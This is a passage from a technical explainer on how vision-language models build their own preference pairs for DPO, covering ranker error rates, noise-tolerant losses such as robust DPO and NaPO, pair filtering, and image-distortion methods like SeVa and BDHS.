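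$$P(\text{flipped}) = \frac{2\arctan(\sigma/\tau)}{2\pi} = \frac{\arctan(\sigma/\tau)}{\pi}$$

The effect of the error depends only on its size relative to the spread in quality. The last column of the table uses the same assumptions for the case where a developer samples five answers and keeps the ones with the highest and lowest scores.

| $\sigma/\tau$ | Flipped labels, two random answers | Flipped labels, best- and worst-scoring of five |
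|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15% | 1% |
| 1 | 25% | 8% |
| 2 | 35% | 22% |

Sampling more candidates helps a lot when the ranker is fairly accurate but much less when it is noisy, because the highest-scoring answer is then often one the ranker overrated.

The formula can also be solved for $\sigma/\tau$ given an agreement rate, which gives a rough test of whether ranker errors are small. If the human choices in the earlier agreement tests were always right, SIMA's judge would have a ratio of about 0.3 with its criteria and 0.8 without them. For the video judge in ISR-DPO, the ratio would be 1 with a description and 3.4 without one. People make mistakes too, so the real ratios may be lower. Even so, the ranker's error seems small compared with the quality gap only in SIMA's test with criteria, where the judge also had a reference answer.

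Training can make a judge more reliable. In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model trains as a judge on data that it generates itself. Filtering kept 19% of this data at the start and 43% by the fourth round. The model's scores on two benchmarks for judges rose by an average of 10% in the first round and 3% in each later one. The increase in the share of data kept suggests that the original judge caused many of the losses, although this share is not an accuracy rate, since a filter can also discard good examples.

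If errors are independent, flipped labels are less serious than you might expect from their number, because they mostly occur in pairs whose answers are close in quality. When $\sigma$ equals $\tau$, the average quality gap in pairs with flipped labels is about half that in correctly labelled pairs. This reasoning does not apply when the ranker makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers.

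### Errors that the ranker shares with the writer

In the plate example, whatever led the model to write "fork" also makes the fork seem likely when the same model judges the answer. This raises the incorrect answer's score, so the ranker's error is no longer independent of the answer's quality.

This limits how much a developer can gain by judging a pair several times and averaging the scores, as Yuan and colleagues did with text. The table assumes that $\sigma$ equals $\tau$ for a single judgement. In the last column, half of the error's variance comes from error that is the same every time the ranker judges the pair.

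| Judgements averaged | Flipped labels if all errors are independent | Flipped labels if half the variance persists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 10% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 20% |

Repeating the judgment can make the label for a particular pair wrong more often. If the correct answer is "knife" but the judge picks "fork" in 70% of runs, a majority vote among three runs is wrong 78% of the time, and a vote among nine is wrong 90% of the time. The majority result also varies less from one vote to the next, so the label looks more reliable.

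Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Alignment in LVLMs with Debiased Self-Judgment*, tested how much such a bias affects a model's judgment of its own answers. LLaVA-1.5-7B described 500 photographs and was then asked of each description, "Is the description accurate?" Each description's score was the logit for "Yes". They compared these scores with FaithScore, which measures the share of a description's claims that are correct. They also had the model score the same descriptions without the images, so these "blind" scores can reflect only what sounds plausible.

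| Rank correlation of self-scores with | LLaVA-1.5-7B | InstructBLIP | mPLUG-Owl2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Blind scores | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A rank correlation of 1 means that two scores put the descriptions in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The models' scores clearly tracked the accuracy of their own descriptions to some extent. The correlation with the blind scores is weaker, and it does not come only from bias, since plausible statements are often true.

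The test also compares descriptions of different photographs. A model may be more accurate and more confident about a simple scene than about a crowded one. That difference would raise the correlation with FaithScore, but it would not help the model choose between two answers about the same crowded scene.

Stronger evidence of a harmful bias comes from removing it. Yang and colleagues subtract the blind score:

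$$S = (1+\alpha)\,S_{\text{image}} - \alpha\,S_{\text{blind}}$$

Suppose the sentence with the fork scores 21 with the image and 20 without it, and the sentence with the knife scores 20 and 16. The fork sentence has the higher raw score. With $\alpha = 1$, the setting in their hallucination tests, the corrected scores are 22 for the fork sentence and 24 for the knife sentence, so the correct sentence ranks higher.

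One experiment used LLaVA-1.5's scores for its own sentences to choose each next sentence of a caption from several candidates. When the model picked sentences at random, 24.4% of captions contained a hallucinated object. Using the raw self-score reduced this to 19.0%, and subtracting the blind score, which the model gives without the image, reduced it to 15.2%. The model's own judgement was therefore useful, but its language habits had caused some of the wrong choices. Subtracting the blind score cannot fix a misreading that comes from the image itself, such as a blurred pen that looks like a knife.

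When Yang and colleagues built preference pairs with the corrected score, some chosen answers were still incorrect and some rejected answers were correct. These results cover three models from 2023, so they do not show how strong the shared bias is in current models.

### SIMA's market scene

SIMA's outdoor market example shows how a judge can reach a reasonable verdict for partly wrong reasons. Wang and colleagues print the reference, the sampled answer (answer 1), the greedy answer (answer 2) and the judge's explanations. LLaVA, the judge, chose answer 2 when its prompt included the three criteria, and Wang and colleagues present this as the correct judgement. The last column shows how the judge treated each detail in its explanation.

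| Detail | In the reference | In answer 1 | In answer 2 | Treatment by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bananas | Yes | No | Yes | In favour of answer 2 |
| Apples | Yes | Yes | Yes | In favour of answer 2 |
| Oranges | No | Yes | Yes | In favour of answer 2 |
| Backpack | Yes | Yes | Yes | Against answer 1 |
| Mobile phone | No | Yes | No | Against answer 1 |

Three of these five details appear in both answers and should cancel out. The other two, the bananas and the phone, favour answer 2, so the label is right when judged against the reference.

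The judge treated the backpack as an error, with the explanation that it was "not present in the ground truth". But the reference mentions a man wearing a backpack, and the preferred answer mentions a backpack too. If the answers had been identical except that only answer 1 mentioned the backpack, the same mistake would have flipped the label.

Without the criteria in the prompt, LLaVA repeated the false criticism about the backpack but changed its verdict, choosing answer 1 for its more specific details. It also criticised answer 2 for giving no details about the backpack, although that answer places one in the background.

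The same model wrote and ranked both answers. It mentioned oranges in both but counted them in favour of only one, which is consistent with a ranker repeating the mistakes it made when writing. However, the reference may have left out oranges that are in the image, so the detail could be correct but credited to only one answer.

One example cannot show how common such reasoning is. But SIMA's agreement test compared only the final choices, so a verdict like this one counts as a success if the human judge also picked answer 2. The 89.8% agreement rate may therefore include other pairs where the model misread something but still made the same choice as the human judge because of a clear difference, like the missing bananas. Closer pairs may have no clear difference to offset a misreading.

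## What noisy pairs do in training, and how they are filtered or down-weighted

DPO treats every label as correct. At the start of training, a flipped label pushes the model as hard as a correct one, but in the wrong direction. A near-tie also changes the model, even though it provides little information about which answer is better. Developers can remove doubtful pairs before training or use a loss that gives them less weight.

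### How flipped labels change the loss

Each DPO update raises the chosen answer relative to the rejected one with weight $\sigma(-u)$, where $u = \beta\Delta(y_w) - \beta\Delta(y_l)$ is the pair's margin, the number inside the logistic function in the DPO loss. The margin measures how far training has already moved the model towards the chosen answer. Before training, every margin is 0, so every pair has a weight of 0.5, whether its label is right or wrong.

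Suppose that a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are flipped and the pairs are otherwise alike. If a correct label gives a push of $g$, a flipped one gives $-g$, so the average push is

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,g - \varepsilon\,g = (1-2\varepsilon)\,g.$$

Flipped labels also limit how far the model can usefully separate the answers. If all correctly labelled pairs share a margin $m$, the flipped ones have a margin of $-m$, and the average loss is

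$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m).$$

This is lowest when $\sigma(m) = 1-\varepsilon$, so $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. SIMA's judge disagreed with the human choices on 10.2% of pairs when given its criteria and on 21.8% without them. The table uses these as flip rates only for illustration.

| Flip rate | Share of the initial push that remains | Margin with the lowest loss |
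|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | No limit |
| 10.2% | 0.80 | 2.18 |
| 21.8% | 0.56 | 1.28 |

At a margin of 2.18, a correctly labelled pair has a weight of 0.10 and a flipped one has a weight of 0.90. Flipped pairs are about nine times rarer, so the two groups' total weights balance. A real model can also learn pairs individually. If training continues for long enough, it may memorise the flipped ones because they have the largest weights.

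The calculation assumes that errors are spread evenly. If the judge prefers the wrong "fork" to the correct "knife" in 70% of pairs about place settings, the factor for those pairs is $1 - 1.4 = -0.4$, and training makes the mistake worse.

An experiment with text-only models shows how much the labels can matter when the answers stay the same. Huang and Goyal collected one answer from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B for each of about 60,000 prompts. They labelled the pairs once with a reward model, which preferred Gemma's answer about 70% of the time, and once by always marking Gemma's answer as chosen. The two sets of labels disagreed on about 30% of the pairs.

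They measured the results partly on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares answers to 805 instructions with those of a GPT-4 model. Its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. By this measure, Llama 3.2 1B scored 14.2% before this training, 20.0% after training on the reward model's labels, and 10.3% after training on the fixed labels. Across two models with four scores each, the reward model's labels improved all eight scores, while the fixed labels lowered six.

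### What the model learns from near-ties

When two answers are nearly tied in quality, the label is close to random, so on average these pairs barely push the model towards better answers. But each pair still gets a full-strength update at the start of training, and that update acts on whatever else differs between the two answers. The effects of random differences mostly cancel out over many pairs, but if the chosen answers share a style, the updates add up and push the model towards that style.

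The fixed labels in Huang and Goyal's experiment had this effect. Gemma used more emojis than Mistral, for instance, and such stylistic differences appeared in the trained models' answers. Both answers in a self-curated pair come from the same model, so their styles usually differ less, but a ranker that scores long or plain answers higher can still create a consistent difference between the chosen and rejected answers.

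Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, measured how much less a model improves when the score gap between chosen and rejected answers is small. They sampled 200 answers per prompt from a text-only model, scored them with a reward model, and built pairs from different points in the score distribution. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.8% before training. When the chosen answer was two standard deviations above the average score and the rejected one was two below it, the win rate rose to 48.2%. When the chosen answer stayed at that level but the rejected one was one standard deviation above the average, the win rate rose only to 34.6%.

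The closer pairs still helped, probably because a capable reward model had labelled them. A vision-language model that ranks its own answers would mislabel more of these pairs.

### When both answers become less likely

The DPO loss can fall even when the chosen answer becomes less probable. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and those may be worse than either answer in the pair.

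They showed this using a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small text model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs. Some of that probability went to a variant of "No" with a leading space, which is harmless, but variants of "Yes" also became more likely.

This happens because a model scores each word in its vocabulary by comparing a list of numbers that represents the text so far with a similar list for that word. Training on this pair moves the text's list in the direction of the list for "No" minus the list for "Never". The subtraction largely cancels what the two words have in common, such as being negative. Any word whose list lies in the remaining direction gets a higher score.

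The next table shows this with invented numbers. Each word has two coordinates, one for how negative it is and one for how common it is as a short reply. Subtracting the coordinates of "Never" from those of "No" gives $(-0.5, 1)$. Multiplying each of a word's coordinates by the matching number in this difference and adding the two results gives the change in the word's score per step.

| Word | Coordinates | Change in score per step | Probability before | Probability after three steps |
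|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (1, 1) | +0.5 | 85% | 46% |
| Never | (1.5, 0) | −0.75 | 10% | 0.1% |
| Yes | (−1, 1) | +1.5 | 5% | 54% |

The loss falls throughout, because "Never" loses much more than "No". Yet the most probable answer is now "Yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal representations over all the tokens of the chosen answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected answer:

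$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \lVert H^+ \rVert^2$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which is large when the two sums are long and point the same way. A high score means that the model represents the two answers as similar, and training on such pairs lowers the chosen answer's probability the most.

When the group trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusals of unsafe requests, its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented the drop and worked better than the usual countermeasure, an extra loss term that directly raises the chosen answer's probability. The filter needs no outside labels because the score comes from the model itself.

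This need not undermine the case for pairs that differ in only one detail, such as "four planes" and "six planes". Razin and colleagues found that measures of word overlap did not identify the harmful pairs, so a small edit does not necessarily cause displacement. Their experiments covered only text models. For pairs about images, a developer can check for displacement by tracking the chosen answers' probabilities during training, since the loss alone does not reveal it.

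### Dropping pairs with close scores

The simplest filter removes pairs whose scores differ by less than some threshold, and it needs no labels beyond those scores. The earlier model of ranker error assumes that quality and errors are normally distributed. Under that model, if the ranker's error is as large as the spread in quality, keeping only the fraction $k$ of random pairs with the largest score differences leaves a share $k/4$ with flipped labels. Keeping every pair gives 25%, keeping half gives 12.5%, and keeping a quarter gives about 6%.

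This works because most flipped labels are in pairs with close scores. It fails when the ranker scores a wrong answer much higher than the correct one. In the earlier example of the wall clock, GPT-4V rated the wrong answer 1.3 points higher, so a filter that requires a difference of at least one point would keep the flipped label.

A pair's usefulness depends on more than the size of its score difference. Across Huang and Goyal's datasets, improvement after training had a correlation of 0.43 with the average reward gap and 0.59 with their measure, which divides the gap by how much the answers differ overall. A filter based only on scores may therefore keep many pairs whose answers differ mainly in irrelevant ways.

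### Keeping pairs on which judgements agree

When a judge ranks the answers, the order-swapping check described earlier can also serve as a filter. The developer keeps a pair only if the same answer wins in both orders. Suppose the judge picks whichever answer comes first in 30% of pairs and decides the rest on content with 90% accuracy. A single run then flips 22% of the labels, with 15 points coming from position and 7 from misjudged content. The swap removes every pair decided by position, so the flip rate among the remaining pairs falls to 10%. These errors come from misreadings that do not depend on the order, so further swaps will not remove them.

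*Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) combines this idea with a second kind of agreement. Mistral-7B, a text-only model, writes and labels its own pairs. The method uses two judging prompts, each with both answer orders, and averages the four results. It then compares the judge with another ranker inside the same model, the reward implied by DPO, $\beta\Delta(y)$, which measures how much more likely an answer has become relative to the reference model.

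In ordinary self-rewarding training, these two rankers disagreed on about half of the pairs in every round, as they would if at least one of them ranked at random. On a benchmark of pairs with known labels, the judge was right only about 50% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues therefore train only on pairs where both rankers agree, and add a loss term that encourages agreement. On the benchmark, labels were more accurate for the pairs where the rankers agreed than for either ranker alone. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate was 24.9%. Leaving out the agreement filter in the last round reduced it to 22.4%, and leaving out the multiple judging prompts in that round reduced it to 23.8%. The differences are modest, partly because every version used the full method in the first two rounds.

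The filter needs no outside labels, although the model first learned to judge from 2,000 examples. Its main risk is that two rankers in one model can make the same mistake. Training them to agree could reinforce that mistake, since both would then favour the same wrong answer.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

A noise-tolerant loss keeps every pair but changes how much each one counts. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) compares two versions. Write $\ell(a,b)$ for the DPO loss of a pair with $a$ as the chosen answer and $b$ as the rejected one:

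$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conservative}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) + \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\ell(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

Conservative DPO treats each label as correct with probability $1-\varepsilon$. Even if every label were correct, the loss would be lowest at a margin of $\log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$, so training doesn't push any pair much further apart than that. This limits memorisation of flipped labels, but it doesn't restore the gradient lost to noise. At the start of training, the noise multiplies the average gradient by $1-2\varepsilon$, and the conservative loss multiplies it by the same factor again.

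Robust DPO instead subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. The label is right with probability $1-\varepsilon$, and the two answers are swapped with probability $\varepsilon$. Averaged over both cases, the terms with the wrong order cancel and the numerator becomes $(1-2\varepsilon)\,\ell(y_w,y_l)$, where $y_w$ is now the truly better answer. Dividing by $1-2\varepsilon$ gives the loss that correct labels would have produced.

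That holds only on average. The loss does not distinguish wrong labels from right ones, and at the start of training it multiplies every update by $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$, including updates from flipped pairs. At a flip rate of 21.8%, that factor is 1.8. At 41%, the rate at which ISR-DPO's video judge disagreed with people when it had no description, the factor is 5.6, so random variation between pairs would also grow considerably. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, suggests an $\varepsilon$ between 0.05 and 0.2 for most real annotation noise, but some self-made labels are probably noisier than that.

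Both losses require an estimate of $\varepsilon$. If people check 500 random pairs and find that 20% are flipped, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points. Both losses also assume that every pair has the same flip rate, which is wrong when the ranker fails mainly on certain kinds of image.

### NaPO for vision-language models

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, change the shape of the loss, so that pairs with suspicious labels count for less. Their loss, NaPO, has a setting $q$ between 0 and 1:

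$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NaPO}} = \frac{1-\sigma(u)^q}{q}$$

As $q$ approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary DPO loss. At $q = 1$ it is $1 - \sigma(u)$, which tolerates noise better but makes learning slower. Differentiating the formula gives each pair a weight of $\sigma(u)^q\,\sigma(-u)$, which is DPO's weight multiplied by $\sigma(u)^q$. The table compares the losses at three margins. A margin of −3 means the model strongly prefers the answer labeled as rejected, so the label may be wrong.

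| Loss | Weight at −3 | Weight at 0 | Weight at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Conservative DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 0.75 | 0.30 | −0.15 |
| Robust DPO, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | 1.29 | 0.83 | 0.38 |
| NaPO, $q = 0.5$ | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| NaPO, $q = 1$ | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

With $q = 1$, the weight is the same at margins of −3 and 3. A flipped pair and a correct pair equally far from 0 therefore get equal weight, so the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones as long as they are in the majority. However, all margins are 0 at the start of training, so NaPO initially treats correct and flipped labels alike. It helps only after the model has learned enough from the correct pairs to give the flipped ones negative margins. It can also reduce the influence of correct labels on the model's most persistent errors, because those pairs have negative margins too.

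Zhang and colleagues tested NaPO on constructed pairs rather than ranked samples. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote the rejected answers with either the image or the question hidden, and the chosen answers came from the RLAIF-V dataset. Such pairs are noisy because the model can guess correctly. For example, it may correctly say that a bear is brown without seeing the image.

To set $q$, they labelled the generated answers in 100 randomly sampled examples by hand. The method needs no other new human labelling. Noisy pairs generally had smaller margins, so their rule raises $q$ when the average margin in a batch is small. The result depends on how the rule measures the margin. For the pairs with hidden images, they average it over the tokens. When they used the sum instead, a score for resisting language habits fell from 36.4 to 22.2.

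With all the data, NaPO scored 44.0 on that measure and DPO scored 32.2. On Object HalBench, 25.7% of answers contained a hallucination with NaPO and 29.0% with DPO. That difference is about ten answers out of 300, so it could be due to chance. With only the hidden-image pairs, DPO beat NaPO on one of the two bias scores, 44.7 to 40.4. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether NaPO can handle noise in model-made data more generally.

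### A classifier that can reject both answers

Most rankers only identify the better of two answers, so both answers in a pair can be wrong. In the on-policy method described earlier, Yu, Xu and colleagues instead check each answer for hallucinations.

They collected 8,400 answers from LLaVA-1.5-7B. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, rated each answer from 0 to 6 using a list of the objects in the image, the question and a reference answer. A rating of 0 to 2 meant the answer contained a hallucination. They then trained a classifier on these labels, based on Qwen2-VL-7B, a newer vision-language model. The classifier agreed with DeepSeek on 90% of held-out answers, but this does not show how often either agrees with people.

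For each training question, the classifier estimates the probability that each of five sampled answers contains a hallucination. The answer with the lowest probability becomes the chosen one if that probability is below 50%, and the answer with the highest becomes the rejected one if that probability is at least 50%. The method drops questions for which all five answers fall on the same side of 50%.

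That filter made a large difference. The next table gives the share of answers that contain a hallucination. The models in the last three rows all start from the model in the second row.

| Training of LLaVA-1.5-7B | Object HalBench | MMHal-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 61% |
| First round, with reference answers as the chosen ones | 48.7% | 50% |
| Second round, without the filter | 19.0% | 65% |
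| Second round, with the filter | 13.7% | 34% |
| Second round, with the filter and reweighting | 12.3% | 30% |

Without the filter, the model had more training data but did worse on both benchmarks. On MMHal-Bench, it even hallucinated more than before any training. Pairs in which both answers are wrong, or both are right, can therefore make a model worse.

The last row adds weights that depend on the margin. The idea comes from a statistical model of comparisons that allows for ties. Yu, Xu and colleagues give the most weight to pairs that this model considers likely ties, on the grounds that the model being trained is still undecided about them:

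$$w(u) = \frac{\nu^2-1}{(1+\nu e^{u})(1+\nu e^{-u})} + \frac{2}{\nu+1}, \qquad \nu = 3$$

This equals 1 at a margin of 0 and approaches 0.5 for very large positive or negative margins. Multiplying it by DPO's weight gives a pair with a margin of −3 a total weight of 0.58 instead of 0.95, a much smaller reduction than NaPO's. The gain was also small, about four answers on each benchmark.

The method depends on more outside resources than the others: DeepSeek's labels, a newer model for the classifier, and a reference answer for every training question. LLaVA still writes the answers in the second round, but it no longer labels them.

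### Best against worst

Pairing the best- and worst-scoring of many candidates widens the gap between the two answers but also favours answers that the ranker overrates. If the ranker's error is as large as the spread in the candidates' true quality, half of the top answer's apparent lead over the average is error, however many candidates there are.

With normally distributed errors, the true gap still grows with the number of candidates. Rare but large errors are more dangerous. If 1% of answers always rank first because of a flaw in the scoring, for example one that rewards listing many objects, such an answer is chosen in 5% of pairs with five candidates, 45% with 60, and 98% with 400.

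Xiao and colleagues found that sampling more candidates eventually stopped helping. When they paired the best and worst answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose from 45.2% with 5 samples to 46.9% with 20, then fell to 43.0% with 60 and 42.0% with 400. They then varied the two answers separately with 400 samples.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
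| Best of 400 | Worst of 400 | 42.0% |
| Two standard deviations above average | Worst of 400 | 39.4% |
| Best of 400 | Two standard deviations below average | 49.1% |
| Best of 400 | Average | 48.2% |
| Two standard deviations above average | Two standard deviations below average | 50.7% |

The rejected answer caused most of the decline. Replacing the worst answer with a less extreme one added 6 to 11 points, whereas overrated answers at the top seem to have done little harm. The worst of 400 answers may be a poor choice because the model almost never produces such a failure, so making it less likely changes little in normal use.

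Xiao and colleagues instead blame overfitting to outliers, and point out that the best-against-worst pairs reached the lowest training loss. Their theoretical argument is weak because it puts the reward model's scores into the DPO loss, although that loss contains only the trained model's own probabilities.

One alternative is to use the best of all samples as the chosen answer and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this rule, results on four models generally improved as the number of samples rose from 5 to 200. The rule needs no human labels, but it assumes a strong reward model. A small vision-language model that ranks its own answers is a much weaker ranker, so overrated answers at the top of its ranking could matter more.

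### Repeated rounds

As a model improves over several rounds of self-curation, its answers may become more alike in quality. If the ranker doesn't improve as much, its errors grow relative to the differences between answers. Under the earlier mislabelling formula, halving the spread in quality raises the flip rate from 25% to 35% and cuts the remaining share of the initial push from 0.50 to 0.30. When each round starts with a fresh reference model, all margins return to 0, and flipped pairs again count as much as correct ones.

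CSR's results are consistent with shrinking gains, since the 7B model improved by only 0.3 points in the last two of its five rounds.

Training rounds can also look more successful than they are, because a ranker's bias toward a certain style pushes the model in the same direction every round. Zhou and colleagues ran ordinary self-rewarding training on Mistral-7B-Instruct and measured the model after each round.

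| Round | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.1% | 23.5% | 1,549 |
| 1 | 26.1% | 26.7% | 1,916 |
| 2 | 27.2% | 24.8% | 2,446 |
| 3 | 28.4% | 24.0% | 2,871 |

The plain win rate rose in every round, but after the benchmark's correction for length, almost all of the first round's gain was gone by the third. With the agreement filter and added consistency training, the same model went from 22.1% to 28.8%, 34.8% and then 35.0%, so better labels made it level off later and at a higher win rate.

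## Building a known difference into the pair instead of ranking

A developer who doubts the ranker can instead construct the pair by making one answer worse or the other better. No judge then has to spot a small difference between two samples. POVID uses GPT-4V to introduce errors, while RLHF-V uses corrections written by people. Several cheaper methods use the model being trained to create the difference, mostly by changing the visual information it receives. Their labels are right only if that change affects the answer as the developer intended.

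### Answering from a distorted image

SeVa, the simplest of these methods, comes from *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024). LLaVA-1.5 answers the same question twice, once with the original image and once with a distorted copy. The answer given with the original image is treated as chosen and the other as rejected. The questions come from LLaVA's training data and mostly concern text in the picture, such as the author's name on a book cover.

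The only check removes pairs whose two answers are identical. That cut 16,000 pairs to about 8,000, so for roughly half the questions the distortion did not change the answer.

Zhu and colleagues compared six kinds of distortion on MM-Vet, a benchmark of open questions that call for recognition, reading, knowledge and some arithmetic.

| Distortion used for the rejected answers | MM-Vet score, LLaVA-1.5-7B |
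|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30.5 |
| Mirror image | 33.7 |
| Random crop | 33.8 |
| Automatically chosen edits | 35.0 |
| Weaker noise | 37.2 |
| Mixture of distortions from MoCo, a method for training image encoders | 37.0 |
| Stronger noise | 34.6 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that moderate distortion works best, because it produces answers that are wrong but still plausible. The table has one score per distortion, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gain from mirror images is surprising, since a mirrored photograph of four planes still shows four planes. They suspect the gain comes from their choice of questions, because mirrored text is hard to read. Researchers who train image encoders use many of the same distortions for the opposite reason, because they assume the distortions preserve the picture's content.

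SeVa's effect on hallucination is less clear. Tan and colleagues tested the released 7B model on AMBER and found hallucinations in 37.3% of its answers, compared with 35.1% for the original LLaVA. SeVa's answers also mentioned slightly more of the objects in the images. They argue that SeVa concentrates on producing bad rejected answers and does nothing about hallucinations in the chosen ones.

### Hiding the image inside the model

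With heavy noise, the model may also say that the image is unclear instead of attempting an answer. When Amirloo and colleagues asked LLaVA-1.6 for the street names on a very noisy picture of a sign, it replied that the image was too blurry to read. Using that reply as the rejected answer does not teach the model to read signs more carefully.

POVID had tried to avoid such replies by giving the model the correct answer up to each token and having it predict only the next one from the noisy image. This produced gibberish such as "The imageliner in the image is not. white." A model already assigns such text a low probability, so it learns little from being trained to reject it.

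The Apple group's alternative, bias-driven hallucination sampling (BDHS), leaves the picture intact but stops the language model from using most of it:

1. **Mask the image.** The vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. BDHS blocks each vector with a probability of 99%, so the language model has to fill most gaps from its language habits.
2. **Start from the reference.** The chosen answer is a reference answer from LLaVA's training data. BDHS cuts each of its sentences at a random point and has the model write a new ending. The next sentence starts from the reference again, so one invented detail does not derail the rest.
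3. **Flip some yes-or-no answers.** If a sentence begins with "yes" or "no", BDHS swaps the word half of the time, because the opening word would otherwise give the ending away.
4. **Check the difference.** A small text model measures how similar the two answers are in meaning. If the similarity is 0.97 or more, BDHS tries again with a new mask and new cuts. The fifth and last attempt drops the reference and keeps whatever the model writes.

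In one example, the reference reads "The jetliner in the image is blue and red" and the BDHS version ends with "white" instead. The two answers differ only in the colour, which the model had to guess.

Amirloo and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.6-7B on 5,000 examples, keeping the chosen answers the same and varying the rejected ones. They graded the MMHal-Bench answers with GPT-4o, which can see the image, because they had disagreed with the original text-only grader in about a fifth of the cases they reviewed. The last column gives the share of labelled objects that the model mentions when it describes an image.

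| Source of the rejected answers | POPE | MMHal-Bench, graded with the image | LLaVA-Bench in the Wild | Objects mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 86.4 | 2.75 | 80.9 | 68.1% |
| Errors from GPT-4V (POVID) | 88.2 | 2.93 | 81.9 | 71.8% |
| BDHS with noise instead of a mask | 88.6 | 2.48 | 84.5 | 75.2% |
| BDHS | 88.8 | 2.71 | 86.3 | 75.6% |
| BDHS, with new rejected answers during training | 88.8 | 2.99 | 85.0 | 74.1% |

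BDHS needs no outside model to write errors, and it beat GPT-4V's errors on three of the four measures. On MMHal-Bench, BDHS helped only when the model generated new rejected answers during training. Keeping the reference wording also mattered on that benchmark, where masking alone scored 2.51.

BDHS takes its chosen answers from LLaVA's training data, so its pairs are not fully self-curated and include any mistakes those answers have.

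### Improving the chosen answer

SENA, the method of Tan and colleagues, builds preference pairs from images alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B writes a question about each image, checks whether it can be answered from the image, and replaces it if not. The model then answers the question, describes the image, and uses the description to revise both texts. The revised texts become the chosen answers, and the model generates the rejected ones from a noisy copy of the image.

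The model was asked which animals were in a picture of a forest. It first answered "Giraffe" and then revised this to "Giraffe and zebras in a forest". It also revised its description, from a zebra lying beside a giraffe to a giraffe and three zebras in a lush forest, with the giraffe eating leaves. The new description adds a count and an action, and the model could have got either wrong. Tan and colleagues use higher CLIP scores to indicate that the revisions are better. But CLIP can also score a caption higher after someone adds an invented object, so higher scores are weak evidence of accuracy.

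Their ablation gives better evidence. Each row shows the model after one round of training, with benchmark scores averaged over three test runs.

| Training | AMBER answers with a hallucination | MMHal-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.1% | 1.90 |
| Noisy-image pairs only | 34.4% | 1.88 |
| The same, with checked questions | 30.4% | 2.01 |
| The same, with revised answers | 31.4% | 2.08 |
| Both, plus an extra loss term | 25.2% | 2.28 |

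Pairs that relied on noise alone hardly changed hallucination. Revising the chosen answers helped, so the revisions probably removed more errors than they added. Checking the questions helped about as much. Before the check, the model asked about the purpose of a phone that was not in the picture, and both answers to such a question are likely to be wrong. The extra loss term, which directly raises the probability of the revised description, accounts for part of the result in the last row.

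### Showing the model more and less of the image

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *P2-DPO*, also change both answers, but they target a failure they often observe in LLaVA-1.5, where the model attends to the right part of an image but still gives the wrong answer. Their method uses the model's attention to locate that part. For the chosen answer, the method gives the model the original image, an enlarged view of the region, and a prompt that directs it there. For the rejected answer, it gives the model the image with the region partly erased.

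A second pair from the same question trains the model to cope with poor image quality. The rejected answer comes from a noisy copy. The chosen answer comes from the clean image, with the score of each possible next token adjusted as follows:

$$s = (1+\lambda)\,s_{\text{clean}} - \lambda\,s_{\text{noisy}}$$

Suppose "fork" scores 5 with either image, while the correct "knife" scores 4.5 with the clean image and 3 with the noisy one. With $\lambda = 1$, "fork" stays at 5 and "knife" rises to 6, so the model outputs "knife". The adjustment favours words that depend on a clear view, much like the blind-score correction for self-judgement. It applies only to tokens that are already plausible given the clean image.

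Zhang and colleagues keep a pair only if both answers read fluently and the difference between their log-probabilities lies within a set range. Neither condition tests whether the chosen answer is true. If the model attends to the wrong object, the enlarged view shows that object more clearly, and the chosen answer may be no better than before.

These pairs are only partly on-policy, as the group calls them. The model writes both answers, but DPO computes every probability with the original image, and the model might rarely give that image the answer it wrote for a partly erased version. The limit on the log-probability difference should remove the worst cases. The group reports that, on hallucination benchmarks, *P2-DPO* outperforms strong methods based on human feedback with a comparable amount of training data.

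### Editing in a single error

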